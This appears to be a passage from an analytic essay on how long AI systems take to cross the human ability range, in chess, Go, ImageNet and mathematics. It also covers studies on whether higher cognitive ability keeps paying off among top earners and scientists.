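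The dates are less certain than they look. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) takes its starting point, a program rated about 800 in 1957, from a chart that gives no source. The end point is also debatable. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, which would make the crossing 40 years long. But one match doesn't establish a higher rating, so AI Impacts waits until 2006, when the program Rybka had 2,902 points on a Swedish list of chess computers and Kasparov had 2,851 on the human list. (Ratings from separate lists are only roughly comparable.)

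*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace 2020) relies on informed guesses about programs of the 1980s, and ends the crossing with AlphaGo's victory over the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in May 2017. An older AI Impacts summary estimated that crossing most of the range took about 25 years. Progress was very uneven. According to Slate Star Codex, the best program of 1997 won a prize for beating an 11-year-old who had given it an 11-stone head start. The human range would have seemed tiny to someone who followed only the six months from September 2015, when no program had yet beaten a professional in an even game, to March 2016, when AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol by four games to one.

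The evidence for draughts is even thinner. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* starts with a program shown on television in 1956, whose strength is unclear. It ends with Chinook, which drew six games with the champion Marion Tinsley in 1994 before he withdrew because of cancer. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020) starts with the game's built-in opponent, which had information that a human player wouldn't have.

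AI crossed the measured human range quickly in classifying photographs, taking about three years. In the ImageNet test, a program names up to five categories for each picture and scores if one of them is correct. For *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), AI Impacts had five untrained people try the test, and their median score was 81%. A program first beat that in 2012, with 85%. A single trained annotator, who had practised on a few hundred images, scored 94.9%, and a program reached 95.5% in 2015. Nobody devotes a career to this task as grandmasters do to chess, so the best possible human might score well above that annotator, and the true crossing time might be longer than three years.

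Alexander suggests that such differences arise because our brains evolved to see, but not to play chess. The worst human chess players may be nearly as bad as the rules permit, so any working program enters the human range immediately. Even untrained people are very good at recognising objects, so programs need many years to reach the bottom of the human range and few to cross it. This explanation fits chess and ImageNet. Alexander had doubts, because in 2017 self-driving cars seemed stuck between the worst and the best human drivers, although driving depends on abilities that evolution gave us. Eye disease also fits poorly, because programs that read images of the retina started just below expert level and still needed about ten years to reach it, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*.

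The choice of tasks may bias the whole table. As one of Alexander's readers pointed out, we compare people with computers only where both have a chance. Nobody holds contests in compiling spreadsheets, which people would lose, or in charming voters, which computers would have lost in 2017. AI Impacts leaves out arithmetic, where the crossing must have been very short, because it says it hasn't investigated it well enough. The data are also incomplete. For *Jeopardy!*, AI Impacts can only guess that crossing the full range would have taken at least a decade. *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, a project that set out to collect more crossing times, moved on to other questions, partly because researchers test some programs only against experts, which leaves no record of when those programs passed the beginners.

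Years are also an imperfect measure of effort. Over the 49 years that chess programs took to cross the human range, the best program gained about 43 Elo points a year, while computing power grew exponentially. If chips had improved twice as fast, programs would probably have crossed the same range in much less time.

Chess programs also kept improving at nearly the same pace after they reached the level of the world champion, without stalling or suddenly shooting ahead. The best rating on the Swedish list rose from 2,902 in 2006 to 3,558 in July 2020, or about 47 points a year.

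### From school arithmetic to research mathematics

Language models, which learn mainly by predicting human text, have crossed much of the human range in mathematics far faster than programs did in chess. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* follows OpenAI's models starting in 2021, when the researchers were delighted that one did almost as well as a group of children.

| Date | Test | Best result |
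|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Primary-school word problems | 55% (children aged 9 to 12 scored 60%) |
| 2023 | Mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admission test | 700 points out of 800 |
| Mid-2023 | Hardest problems from high-school competitions | 23% |
| End of 2024 | The same competition test | 95% |
| July 2025 | International Mathematical Olympiad | gold-medal level |
| July 2025 | FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems | about 5% |
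| September 2026 | FrontierMath Tier 4, corrected set | 97.6% |

The models also got a perfect score on the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. When Mark Chen, now OpenAI's chief research officer, took that examination at school, he was one of nine entrants out of 8,586 to do so.

The last row comes from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位), reports that Astra then solved the one problem that no AI system had yet solved. Epoch AI, which runs the test, declared it saturated, meaning that it can no longer separate the best models.

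The two Tier 4 scores come from different versions of the test. The 2025 set had 50 problems, and the 2026 set had 43 after Epoch AI corrected errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Faulty questions may therefore have caused some of the failures in 2025. If we ignore this and treat the test as a single opponent in the Elo system, the odds of solving a problem rose by a factor of about 770 in 14 months. That equals about 1,150 Elo points, a gain that took chess programs about 27 years. The comparison is very rough, but faulty questions could hardly explain all of the difference.

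So the models went from slightly below a primary-school child to Olympiad gold in four years, and to solving nearly all of Tier 4 in five. It is harder to say whether they have matched the best mathematicians, because set problems don't test whether someone can choose a good question or build a new theory. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* presents Epoch AI's next test, a set of 68 problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026. OpenAI has claimed proofs of several famous open problems, but Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that mathematicians complain they can't properly check some of them.

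### What Yudkowsky conceded

In 2025 a user on X wrote that the idea of a tiny gap between the village idiot and Einstein had turned out to be completely wrong. Yudkowsky agreed that he had underestimated the distance, partly out of youthful idealism. But he pointed out that AI had crossed it in about five years, less than 7% of the field's 75-year history. He added that AI had arguably reached the village idiot's level only with GPT-4o or o1, two OpenAI models from 2024. He also said he had won one of the few clear bets his peers had offered against him on this subject, apparently about AI winning gold at the Mathematical Olympiad.

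Five years is short compared with 75, but longer than Yudkowsky once expected. In a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, he predicted that AI would at some point leap far beyond everything else around in weeks or hours, rather than years or decades. Today's models don't strictly refute this, since the leap could still come, but they do count against the idea that AI would be almost incapable of intellectual work until shortly before it overtook us.

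The 7% is also a share of calendar time, whereas the claim is about effort. Companies have almost certainly spent more on AI in the past five years than everyone spent in the preceding seventy. Crossing the human range has taken far more than 7% of the money, computing power and labour that have gone into AI.

Readers of the exchange disagreed about what Yudkowsky had conceded. One had long considered the diagram a mistake and welcomed the admission. Another was puzzled, because he took the original essay to be about the enormous room above Einstein, and no result from language models had changed that. Yudkowsky then explained that he had been wrong about how long AI would take to go from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein, and that he hadn't thought either he or his critic was talking about the space above Einstein. He therefore conceded much of the effort claim but kept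 the headroom claim, which the narrow-range reply depends on.

### Imitation, knowledge and uneven ability

Some of those readers thought the diagram had been wrong from the start, because people differ widely in ability however similar their brains are. Others tried to explain the slow crossing without giving up the idea that the human range is narrow.

One proposal is that language models quickly reached a roughly human level by imitating the text by ordinary people that fills the internet. On this view, progress beyond that point is slow because text that would teach a model to think like a brilliant person is scarce. The gap between ordinary and brilliant minds might still be small, and a different kind of AI could cross it quickly.

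If this is right, progress should slow as models approach the level of skilled humans, but the record of 2025 and 2026 shows no slowdown. Models beat Tier 4 in 14 months. METR's figures from January 2026 show the time horizon doubling every 89 days since 2024, compared with about 196 days over the whole period since 2019. Later measurements by other organisations put the doubling time nearer to four months. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues concluded from METR's tests of public models that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and getting harder to measure (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*).

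The reader who proposed the imitation explanation replied that steady trends like these across successive models may hide a real change in how hard progress is. The reader argued that a single training run takes a model from random output to something like human ability within months, whereas every advance after that has required researchers to invent something new. That is possible, but it makes the explanation much harder to test, because researchers also had to invent the methods that got models to the human level.

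Mathematics may also be a special case. Mint notes that mathematical answers are right or wrong, so a model can learn from its own mistakes and needn't rely on copying experts. The imitation explanation is therefore most plausible for work in which nobody can quickly check the answer, such as diplomacy or running a company. We should expect slower progress there, but we can't infer from the mathematics record how much slower. Imitation also can't be the general reason for slow crossings, because most chess programs searched through possible moves instead of copying human games, and they still took half a century to cross the human range.

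A second group of readers attributed the slow crossing to models' reliance on knowledge. A model has read far more than any person could, including many worked examples of how to solve problems, and this may make up for mediocre intelligence. They argued that performance improves less with added knowledge than with added intelligence, so a model that advances mainly by learning more will cross the human range slowly, even if the village idiot and Einstein differ little in intelligence. As evidence that machines need more experience, they said that a person improves far more over 1,000 games of chess or Go than a program does.

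A critic replied that hardly anyone has tried to make game programs learn from few games, since a program can easily play millions against itself. By the critic's rough figures, these programs' networks are also about 100 times smaller than language models, which are 10 to 100 times smaller than the human brain. Larger networks learn more from each example, so the gap may be weak evidence about intelligence.

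If the knowledge explanation is right, models should do badly on problems unlike anything they have studied. Results on Tier 4 seem to count against this, because its problems are at research level and can't be solved by remembering textbook answers. A defender of the explanation can reply that models have learned the methods of thousands of mathematicians and combine them well. But if "knowledge" includes knowing how to solve new problems, it is hard to see what intelligence adds, and one reader therefore wondered whether the two should be separate ideas at all. A better test would be to give people and models the same small amount of material on an entirely new subject and compare how much each learns.

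A third explanation is that AI's abilities are uneven. A model can be worse than the village idiot at some things and better than Einstein at others, so its average stays within the human range for years even if it crosses that range quickly in each skill. Alexander considered this idea in 2017. He thought self-driving cars were already better than people at judging distances and reacting quickly, but worse at coping with ice or with animals on the road. But he found it surprising that the averages land within the narrow human range so often.

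This explanation predicts large differences between tasks in the same field, and the newest data fit it well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the company's own research, its agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, 35% at launching them and 25% at writing the code that serves finished models to users. These are OpenAI's own estimates, but a company has little reason to invent such uneven and unflattering results.

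Uneven ability also makes it unclear when the crossing begins and ends. Some readers argued that AI hasn't entered the human range until it can fully replace the least able people in a profession, and that in many professions it couldn't do so in 2025, even though it was better at most of the individual tasks. By that standard, the prediction of a rapid crossing is still unsettled for those professions, but Olympiad medals also can't count as evidence that the crossing was quick.

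### Crossing times and power

Crossing times matter mostly for forecasts of how fast AI will improve. People will live for a long time with systems that are good but not superhuman if a typical crossing takes decades, but they will have little time to adapt if it takes five years or less. AI Impacts warns that past crossings are a weaker guide if future progress comes about in a new way, such as through AI systems that improve AI. AI systems already do some of this work, although people still direct it. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% to 46%.

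We can't tell from a crossing time how much room there is above the human range. Chess programs took about five decades to reach the best humans, and draughts programs took about four. In draughts, there was little room above that level. Tinsley drew six games in his match with Chinook, and thirteen years later computer scientists proved that perfect play from the starting position leads to a draw. In chess, the best programs gained more than 650 points after passing Kasparov's rating. A superhuman chess program therefore has a far greater advantage over a human champion than a superhuman draughts program can have, even though the crossing times were similar.

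The time it took to build a system does not affect what the system can do once it exists. Rybka would have been just as strong in 2006 if chess programs had taken five years instead of 49 to reach that level. To find out whether superhuman ability brings power, we need to know how much people or machines gain from added ability, which crossing times do not measure.

The speed of the crossing also matters indirectly, through competition. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has argued that merely very powerful AI will arrive before incredibly powerful AI, probably by years, and will already have transformed the economy. In that case, the first system to surpass every human would face rivals almost as able as itself, as well as governments and companies with years of experience with such systems. Its small lead over the next-best system would limit its power even if the returns to ability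 were very high.

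## Whether more ability still pays within the top percentile

Chollet claims that added intelligence stops helping above an IQ of about 130. The narrow-range reply does little to answer this, because a narrow range of ability doesn't flatten the slope of achievement against ability. Several research groups have tested claims like his by linking people's test scores in youth to what they achieved decades later. On a normal distribution, about 2.3% of people have an IQ above 130, and the top 1% starts at about 135.

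### The Swedish plateau

The best-known evidence for a plateau comes from Sweden. In *The plateauing of cognitive ability among top earners*, Keuschnigg, van de Rijt and Bol (2023) linked 59,387 men's enlistment test scores at age 18 or 19 to their average wages from age 35 to 45. Average ability rises with wages up to about €60,000 a year, then levels off at about one standard deviation above the mean. The top 1% of earners score slightly lower than the men earning just below them.

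Chance is a poor explanation for the plateau. The top 1% of earners contains only about 590 men, but the random error in their average score is less than 0.05 SD, and the curve is roughly flat across the whole top tenth.

The pattern for occupational prestige is similar but weaker. Linköping University (2023), where Keuschnigg works, reports that among highly regarded professions such as medicine, law and politics, men in the more prestigious ones are no cleverer than men in the others. This partly answers the objection that clever people choose interesting work over well-paid work, since many interesting jobs are prestigious.

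Keuschnigg and colleagues had expected a plateau. They reasoned that a wealthy family or an early lucky break matters most for the best jobs, because one success makes the next more likely. In *You're right*, a news report on the research, Low (2023) quotes their conclusion that family resources or luck, more than ability, probably drive extreme success. In a statement from the University of Amsterdam (2023), Bol says luck "probably plays a major role". But the analysis leaves out motivation and social skills, which could also separate the highest earners from the merely well paid.

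Pay can rise without any rise in talent. Böhm, Metzger and Strömberg (2018), in *Since You're So Rich, You Must*, studied the surge in financial-sector wages using Swedish records that include ability scores. They found no improvement in the talent of finance workers, either on average or at the top. If pay depends heavily on whether someone happens to work in finance, ability is a weaker predictor of where they rank among the highest earners.

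### Ability at a given income, and income at a given ability

Keuschnigg and colleagues sorted men by income and compared average ability across income levels. Chollet claims something about whether people with more ability achieve more, so testing his claim requires sorting people by ability and comparing their average success. The two methods can produce curves with completely different shapes.

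Suppose that 1% of people in a country hold top jobs, and each extra SD of ability multiplies a person's chance of getting one by about 2.7. Ordinary jobs pay 300,000 kronor a year. Top jobs pay 2 million on average, but how much a particular top job pays depends only on luck.

| Ability | Chance of a top job | Average pay (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.6% | 310 |
| +1 SD | 1.6% | 328 |
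| +2 SD | 4.5% | 376 |
| +3 SD | 12% | 507 |

In this country, average pay rises at an increasing rate with ability, so even the cleverest people would earn more on average if they were cleverer. Yet people in top jobs average only 1 SD above the mean in ability, because moderately able people far outnumber very able ones. Luck alone sets pay within top jobs, so the best-paid people in those jobs are no cleverer than the others. If we sorted the population by income, average ability would therefore level off at exactly 1 SD above the mean.

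In *IQ & Income*, the blogger persistentruminator accepts that the two questions differ but thinks the difference is easy to exaggerate. He argues that if an IQ above 115 greatly raised people's earnings, the average IQ of high earners should be above 115. The imaginary country is a counterexample, because someone at +3 SD there is 20 times as likely as an average person to have a top job, yet the average IQ in those jobs is still 115.

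Barak and Edelman's evidence is also of the first kind, because they sorted men by occupation and compared their scores. Chief executives of large Swedish firms score 0.85 SD above the mean on average. If their scores are normally distributed and vary as much as other men's, each extra SD multiplies a man's chance of running such a firm by about 2.3, and a man at +3 SD has about 13 times the chance of an average man. If the executives' scores vary less, men with very high scores have a smaller advantage and might even have a disadvantage. We therefore can't infer how much high ability helps from the executives' average score alone.

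A 2012 model by Denrell and Liu shows how average ability could even fall at the very top of the income scale. As Oikofuge's *Keuschnigg et al.: The Plateauing of Cognitive Ability Among Top Earners* explains, Denrell and Liu gave simulated people different levels of skill and put them through repeated trials. When success depended only on skill, the people with the most successes were also the most skilled. When each success made the next more likely, the people with the most successes were less skilled on average than those with somewhat fewer.

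This happens because the most skilled people already succeed nearly every time, so a lucky start can't help them much. It helps moderately skilled people a great deal, and there are far more of them, so they come to dominate the group with the most successes. More skill still improves a person's chances at every stage. Denrell and Liu got similar results by adding enough random noise to each person's performance.

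So the Swedish plateau is compatible with continuing returns to ability, and studies that sort Swedish men by test score find such returns. *Monetary Valuation of Children's Cognitive Outcomes in Economic Evaluations*, a review, describes one such study, in which earnings rose most steeply with ability among the lowest scorers and at a similar rate in all the other groups. *The Labor Market Returns to Cognitive and Noncognitive Ability* (Lindqvist and Vestman, 2011), which also uses the enlistment records, reports that men who did badly at work typically lacked the qualities measured in the psychologists' interview, while cognitive ability better predicted skilled workers' wages.

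The plateau still supports part of the weak-returns objection. If it is real, the highest earners among well-paid men are no cleverer than the others. Perhaps the same is true of people who compete for the highest offices. If so, greater cognitive ability may help someone become a contender but not help them win.

### Finland and Norway

In a preliminary note, *On the Shape of the Ability-Earnings Relation* (2023), Marko Terviö checked whether the plateau also appears in Finland. He used records of men born between 1962 and 1974 who took the army's tests as conscripts. His strictest sample has 336,000 men with a cognitive score and earnings data for every year from age 35 to 45, the same ages as in the Swedish study.

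The Finnish cognitive test has 40 multiple-choice questions each on visual patterns, words and arithmetic. Terviö combined the three scores using the weights that best predict earnings. This could have made the relationship between scores and earnings look stronger than it is, but the army's own nine-point score gave nearly the same curve.

In both Sweden and Finland, average ability is roughly flat across the lower-earning 40% of men and then starts to rise. The pattern is similar in the two countries until the top tenth of earners, where average ability levels off in Sweden but rises more steeply in Finland. Among the top 1% of Finnish earners, 29% have the highest of the nine scores, a larger share than at any other level of pay. In Sweden, the share with the highest score is flat from the 90th to the 97th percentile of pay and then falls steeply.

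Terviö also sorted the Finnish men by ability and again found no plateau. Average earnings rise along the whole range, almost in a straight line from the 15th to the 90th percentile of ability and a little more steeply above that.

He later repeated the analysis with Bernt Bratsberg and Ole Rogeberg for more than 350,000 men in Finland and as many in Norway. Their paper, *Steeper at the Top*, appeared in the same journal as the Swedish study (online in 2024, in the June 2025 issue), with a replication package (Terviö and Bratsberg, 2024). The abstract reports very similar results in both countries (reprinted in Marginal Revolution, *IQ matters more at the very top*, 2024). The top 1% of earners score about 1 SD higher than median earners, and median earners score about 0.5 SD higher than the bottom 1%. In both countries, scores rise most steeply with earnings among the highest earners.

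The researchers ranked earnings in percentiles, which makes even a straight-line relationship between ability and earnings look steeper near the top than in the middle. This is because neighbouring percentiles of a bell-shaped distribution are much further apart near the top. The 98th and 99th are 0.27 SD apart, and the 50th and 51st only 0.025 SD. The table compares Terviö's figures with the simplest straight-line relationship, in which ability and earnings are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.43. That correlation makes the two columns agree for the top 1%.

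| Earnings percentile | Average test percentile, Finland | Average test percentile, straight line plus noise |
|---|---|---|
| 80th | 60 | 60 |
| 90th | 68 | 65 |
| Top 1% | 80 | 80 |

The straight line fits the upper end of the Finnish data well, so the data are good evidence that returns continue, but weak evidence that each extra SD of ability is worth more than the one before. Average earnings in euros do curve upwards, as we should expect when a few people earn far more than everyone else.

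The Finnish results also leave a lot of room for other influences. The average man in the top 1% of earners is at the 80th percentile of ability, so one man in five scores higher. Tyler Cowen, who posted the abstract on Marginal Revolution, adds that top performers in virtually any field are "extremely smart", which is too strong for an average about one standard deviation above the mean. Low scorers are nearly absent among top earners, as the abstract notes, but men with moderately high scores are common.

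### Why Sweden might differ

The Swedish and Finnish researchers both sorted men by income, so the direction of sorting can't explain why the results differ between the two countries. Terviö called the difference a mystery and doubted that the two economies reward ability so differently.

One of his suggestions is that the countries distinguish earnings from investment income differently. Business owners can often choose whether to pay themselves a salary or take profits. The Swedish study counts wages, so it would miss much of what an able business owner gains. Two other Swedish findings make this more plausible. *The Different Returns to Cognitive Ability in the Labor and Capital Markets* (Bastani, Karlsson and Waldenström, 2023) found that cognitive ability predicts income from capital much better than it predicts earnings from work. VoxEU's *The ability gradient in tax responsiveness*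 reports that men in the top tenth of ability respond twice as strongly as the average man to a large jump in the tax rate, partly because able business owners shift their income to avoid it. But Terviö got almost the same Finnish curve when he left out income from running a business.

He also suggests that young men who didn't care about the test answered carelessly, and that in Sweden an unusual number of them later became very rich. Swedes took the test before their service began and Finns in its first weeks, so their motivation may have differed. But any such difference would have to affect the highest earners and hardly anyone else.

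Persistentruminator thinks the explanation is career stage. He points to a breakdown of the Swedish data by years since a man started work. After ten years, average ability is roughly flat among the top four percentiles of pay. After twenty years, it still rises with pay, although more slowly above the 90th percentile. This is some reason to doubt that the plateau is permanent. Career stage can't explain the disagreement with Finland, however, because the main results in both countries use pay at the same ages.

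The samples also differ in who they include, which may matter more. According to the Swedish researchers' description, quoted in washparkprophet (2023), a blog by an American lawyer, about 670,000 men entered the labour market between 1991 and 2003. The sample is the 59,387 of them who were born in Sweden, took the test in suitable years and had wage records for all eleven years around age 40. Some had taken the test by 1977, so they must have been over thirty when they entered the labour market. Terviö's sample isn't restricted by when men entered the labour market, and it is nearly six times as large, for a country with about half as many people. If high earners in the Swedish sample had unusual careers, the plateau might not hold for Swedish men in general.

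The Finnish records are also flawed. In the version Terviö used, Statistics Finland had replaced every wage in the top 1% with the median wage of that group. This hides how much the very highest earners make and would tend to flatten the curve near the top, but he still found that it gets steeper.

A plateau in ability among top earners appears in the Swedish data but not in the Finnish or Norwegian data, which cover far more men, so it looks like the exception. Even if the Swedish result is correct, its absence in two very similar neighbouring countries means it can't be a general fact about intelligence.

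### Tests for a threshold in Britain and the United States

*Can You Ever Be Too Smart for Your Own Good?* (Brown, Wai and Chabris, 2021) is a broader test of the popular idea that ability stops helping, or starts to do harm, above an IQ of 100 or 120. It uses four long-running studies of representative groups in Britain and the United States, with 48,558 participants in all and records going back to 1957. For each study, it compares ability in youth with later occupational, educational, health and social outcomes.

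Brown and colleagues measured how much of the variation in each outcome a straight-line relationship with ability explains, and how much more a curve explains. The straight line explained an average of between 0.2% and 25.6%, depending on the kind of outcome. The curve added only about 0.1 percentage points on average, and the few larger bends mostly failed to reappear in other groups or later surveys. They conclude that greater ability is generally an advantage and almost never a disadvantage, and that there is no threshold beyond which it stops helping.

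Their measure is much better at detecting a low threshold than a high one. Suppose ability explains 15% of the variation in some outcome but has no effect above a certain IQ. The table shows how much more of the variation in the outcome a perfectly fitting curve could then explain than a straight line.

| IQ at which ability stops helping | Share of people above it | Extra variation explained by the curve |
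|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 4 percentage points |
| 120 | 9% | 0.4 points |
| 130 | 2.3% | 0.08 points |
| 135 | 1% | 0.03 points |

A typical result of 0.1 points is strong evidence against a complete plateau at 100 and good evidence against one at 120. But a complete plateau at 130 would produce an even smaller number than the one Brown and colleagues describe as practically insignificant, because so few people score above 130 that they hardly affect an average over everybody. This part of the study therefore can't settle whether Chollet is right to choose 130.

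Thresholds may also exist for some outcomes and not for others. In a 2013 study by Jauk and colleagues, cited in *Does IQ predict outcomes only on the "left" side* (Erceg, Greenberg and Cobeta, 2024), the number of ideas people produced stopped rising with IQ at about 85, and the originality of their ideas stopped rising at about 100. But creative achievement, meaning what people had actually done, had no threshold. Someone who had measured only the number of ideas would have concluded that intelligence stops mattering for creative work below the average IQ.

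### Test ceilings

Most of these tests can't distinguish between people at the very top. *The Long-Term Cognitive and Socioeconomic Consequences of Birth Intervals* explains that the Swedish army converts the result of each part of its test to a score from 1 to 9, adds up the scores and converts the total to the same scale. *Correlation between cognitive ability and educational attainment weakens over birth cohorts* explains that Norway also reports one score from 1 to 9, based on timed tests of arithmetic, word similarities and figures.

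On such a scale, the highest score should go to the top 4% of people, those with an IQ above about 126. A one-in-25 man and a one-in-a-million man both get a 9. If ability stopped helping at an IQ of 130, or if its benefits doubled there, the nine-point scores would barely show it.

The ceiling on nine-point scores doesn't produce the Swedish plateau. High earners in Sweden average about 7, well below the maximum, and Terviö found no plateau in Finland with the same kind of score. But because of the ceiling, none of the research on nine-point scores compares people within the top percentile. Terviö's finer scores, from 120 questions, let him sort men into a hundred groups. The top-scoring 1% are still a single group, so he could compare them with the next 1% but not with each other.

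To tell the most able people apart, testers need questions that most of those people get wrong. The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth, which the psychologist Julian Stanley began in the United States in 1971, did this by giving the SAT college admission test to able children of 12 or 13. Nearly all children in the top 1% of their age group get full marks on ordinary school tests, but their SAT scores are spread over most of the scale. The researchers then followed the children into adulthood.

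In 2010, Robertson and colleagues used this project to compare outcomes within the top 1%. Erceg and colleagues report that, in this group, differences in ability at 13 were still associated with differences in educational, occupational and creative outcomes decades later. The top quarter of the group earned more doctorates, published more research and obtained more patents than the bottom quarter. If ability is normally distributed, the average IQs of those quarters are about 147 and 136. So a gap of about 0.7 SD, entirely above Chollet's limit, was enough to produce visible differences in achievement.

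The International Mathematical Olympiad selects even more narrowly, since each country sends at most six school students a year. *Invisible Geniuses* (Agarwal and Gaulé, 2020) followed people who competed between 1981 and 2000. Each extra point, out of a possible 42, was associated with about 2.6% more mathematical publications later in life and 4.5% more citations. A ten-point lead would then correspond to about 29% more publications and 55% more citations. Selecting people from such a narrow range of ability should make any correlation small, but the slope is clearly above zero.

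These two studies are the most direct evidence against a plateau at 130, though neither isolates ability. A teenager who loves mathematics practises more, scores higher and is more likely to become a mathematician, so part of the relationship may come from interest. A 13-year-old may also get into better courses and meet better teachers because of an exceptional score. To exclude these effects, researchers would need to compare people with equal interest and opportunities but different ability, who are hard to find.

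Both studies also measure success in fields where most of the work is reasoning. Finnish data on inventors have the same limitation. Terviö cites a study by Aghion and colleagues in which about 7% of men with the highest score on a visual-pattern test had filed patents, compared with less than 1% of men below the median. But inventing, unlike running a ministry, draws on abilities close to those the test measures.

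### What continuing returns are worth to each side

This evidence most weakens Chollet's version of the weak-returns objection. He said there was no evidence that people far above an IQ of 130 are more likely to have an impact in their field, but there is such evidence in science and mathematics. However, his own example was an IQ of 170, and hardly anybody scores that high. The comparison within the top 1% is mostly between people with IQs in the 130s and people with IQs in the 140s, so returns could still level off somewhat higher up.

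Evidence that returns continue within the top percentile is less of a problem for Barak and Edelman's version of the argument, because they claim only that returns in leadership are modest. Returns can continue at every level of ability and still be modest. In Finland, men in the top 1% of ability had a wage in the national top 1% in about 11% of the years between ages 35 and 45. That is many times the average person's chance, but they still earned less in most years, so a critic can fairly say that something other than ability usually decides who earns a top wage.

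The data help the narrow-range reply mainly by weakening an objection to it. A plateau in every country, whether researchers sorted people by income or by ability, would have been real evidence against premise 3, and no such plateau appears in the data. But a curve that still rises at an IQ of 147, about 3 SD above the mean, gives the reply little support, because the reply is about machines that might be 20 SD above the mean.

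No study described here measures power over other people. Wages are a poor substitute, because a minister earns less than many surgeons, and patents are worse. Keuschnigg and colleagues studied prestigious jobs partly because their holders have the most economic and political power. They found that ability levelled off in these jobs, although less clearly than for pay. A better test would give a large group of young people an exam hard enough to rank those within the top 1%, then record who goes on to control budgets, command armies or win votes. Even a sample of several million, though, would include only a few future heads of government.

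## Exceptional individuals in science, invention and war

Wechsler thought that geniuses owe their vast output to only slightly greater capacity. Output is easier to count than capacity, and in science, invention and air combat it has a heavy tail, meaning that a few people account for a large share of the total. People who expect a lot from superhuman AI can take this as evidence that small differences in ability have large effects, while their critics can take it as evidence that humans already differ enormously in ability.

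### Papers, patents and air victories

In 1926 Alfred Lotka counted the publications of chemists and physicists. *Lotka's frequency distribution of scientific productivity* (Coile, 1977) reports that the number of people with n publications was about 1/n² of the number with one, and that about 60% of all the authors had only one. By this rule, for every 100 authors with one paper, about 25 have two, 11 have three and one has ten.

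Under this rule, now known as Lotka's law, a small group writes much of the literature. If nobody writes more than 100 papers, about 6% of authors write ten or more, and together they write 45% of the total. If the limit is 1,000 papers, the group is still about 6% of authors but writes 62% of the total. The exponent varies between disciplines.

Lotka counted only people who had published something, but William Shockley, who shared a Nobel Prize for the transistor, collected figures on whole research staffs, including those who published nothing. Shockley (1957), in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, reports that some people produce science at least fifty times faster than others, while people differ far less in how fast they run a mile or speak. Zener (1968), in *An Analysis of Scientific Productivity*, describes a typical research laboratory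 of this kind, where more than a third of the staff published nothing in four years and a very small fraction wrote much of the total. Shockley also found the same kind of inequality in patents, according to an ecologist's blog post, *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*.

The best data from war come from Simkin and Roychowdhury's *Theory of aces*, which lists the victories of all 2,894 German fighter pilots in the First World War.

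| Credited victories | Pilots | Share of pilots | Share of all victories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,567 | 54% | 0% |
| 1 to 4 | 935 | 32% | 25% |
| 5 to 19 | 317 | 11% | 41% |
| 20 or more | 75 | 2.6% | 34% |

Aces, defined as pilots with five or more victories, made up 13.5% of the pilots and scored three quarters of the victories.

Fame is much more unequal than achievement. In an earlier paper with the same main title, Simkin and Roychowdhury counted how many web pages mentioned each of the 392 German aces in 2003. Manfred von Richthofen, the "Red Baron", had 80 victories, or 1.6% of the aces' total, but 27% of the web pages. On average, fame grew exponentially with victories, so an ace with 80 would be about 19 times as famous as one with 40. Anyone who judges exceptional people by how often they are mentioned will therefore overestimate their lead over the rest.

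### Shockley's eight factors

Shockley wanted to explain how people who differ only moderately could differ so much in output. He suggested that a researcher has to clear eight hurdles to publish a paper:

1. think of a good problem
2. work on it
3. recognise a worthwhile result
4. decide when to stop and write it up
5. write adequately
6. learn from criticism
7. submit the paper to a journal
8. persist with any changes the journal wants

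If p₁ is the researcher's chance of clearing the first hurdle, p₂ the second, and so on, then

output ∝ p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × … × p₈

Because the factors multiply, someone who is 50% better than a colleague at all eight publishes about 26 times as much (1.5⁸).

| Compared with a typical researcher | Output |
|---|---|
| 50% better at one factor | 1.5 times |
| 50% better at four factors | 5 times |
| 50% better at all eight | 26 times |
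| 50% better at seven, a tenth as good at the eighth | 1.7 times |

A product of many independent factors follows a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the output follows a bell curve. Shockley found this distribution in his laboratories.

How common such productive people are depends on whether the factors are correlated. Suppose that someone who is 50% better than average at a factor is one standard deviation above the mean on a logarithmic scale. If the eight factors are independent, about one researcher in 430 reaches 26 times the typical output. If a single underlying quality raises all eight, one in six does. General intelligence could be part of such a quality, but submitting a paper that may be rejected and revising it for the third time probably depend more on temperament. If intelligence improves only four of the factors, a 50% advantage in each multiplies output by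 five.

Shockley's choice of eight factors is also a guess. Zener refitted Shockley's Los Alamos data, on 161 men with 258 publications, using three factors. A researcher would then have to be almost three times as good at each to produce 26 times as much. Publication counts can't show whether the productive scientists were slightly better at many things or much better at a few, so Shockley's model shows only that small differences in ability *could* be enough to produce large differences in output.

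The model also limits what a superhuman researcher could gain, because no probability can exceed 1. If a typical researcher clears each hurdle half the time, one who is 50% better clears it three quarters of the time and publishes 26 times as much. A machine that never failed would publish 256 times as much as the typical researcher, but only ten times as much as the exceptional one. To do better, it would have to make more attempts or choose more important problems, and a count of papers doesn't measure importance.

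Other explanations for the heavy tail don't require large differences in ability. Several readers of the ecologist's blog post mention the Matthew effect, in which researchers who receive credit early attract more money and better colleagues, and then publish more. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price showed in 1976 that such a process leads to distributions like Lotka's. Another reader points out that people who are bad at one hurdle can find a collaborator who is good at it, so social skill may make up for other weaknesses.

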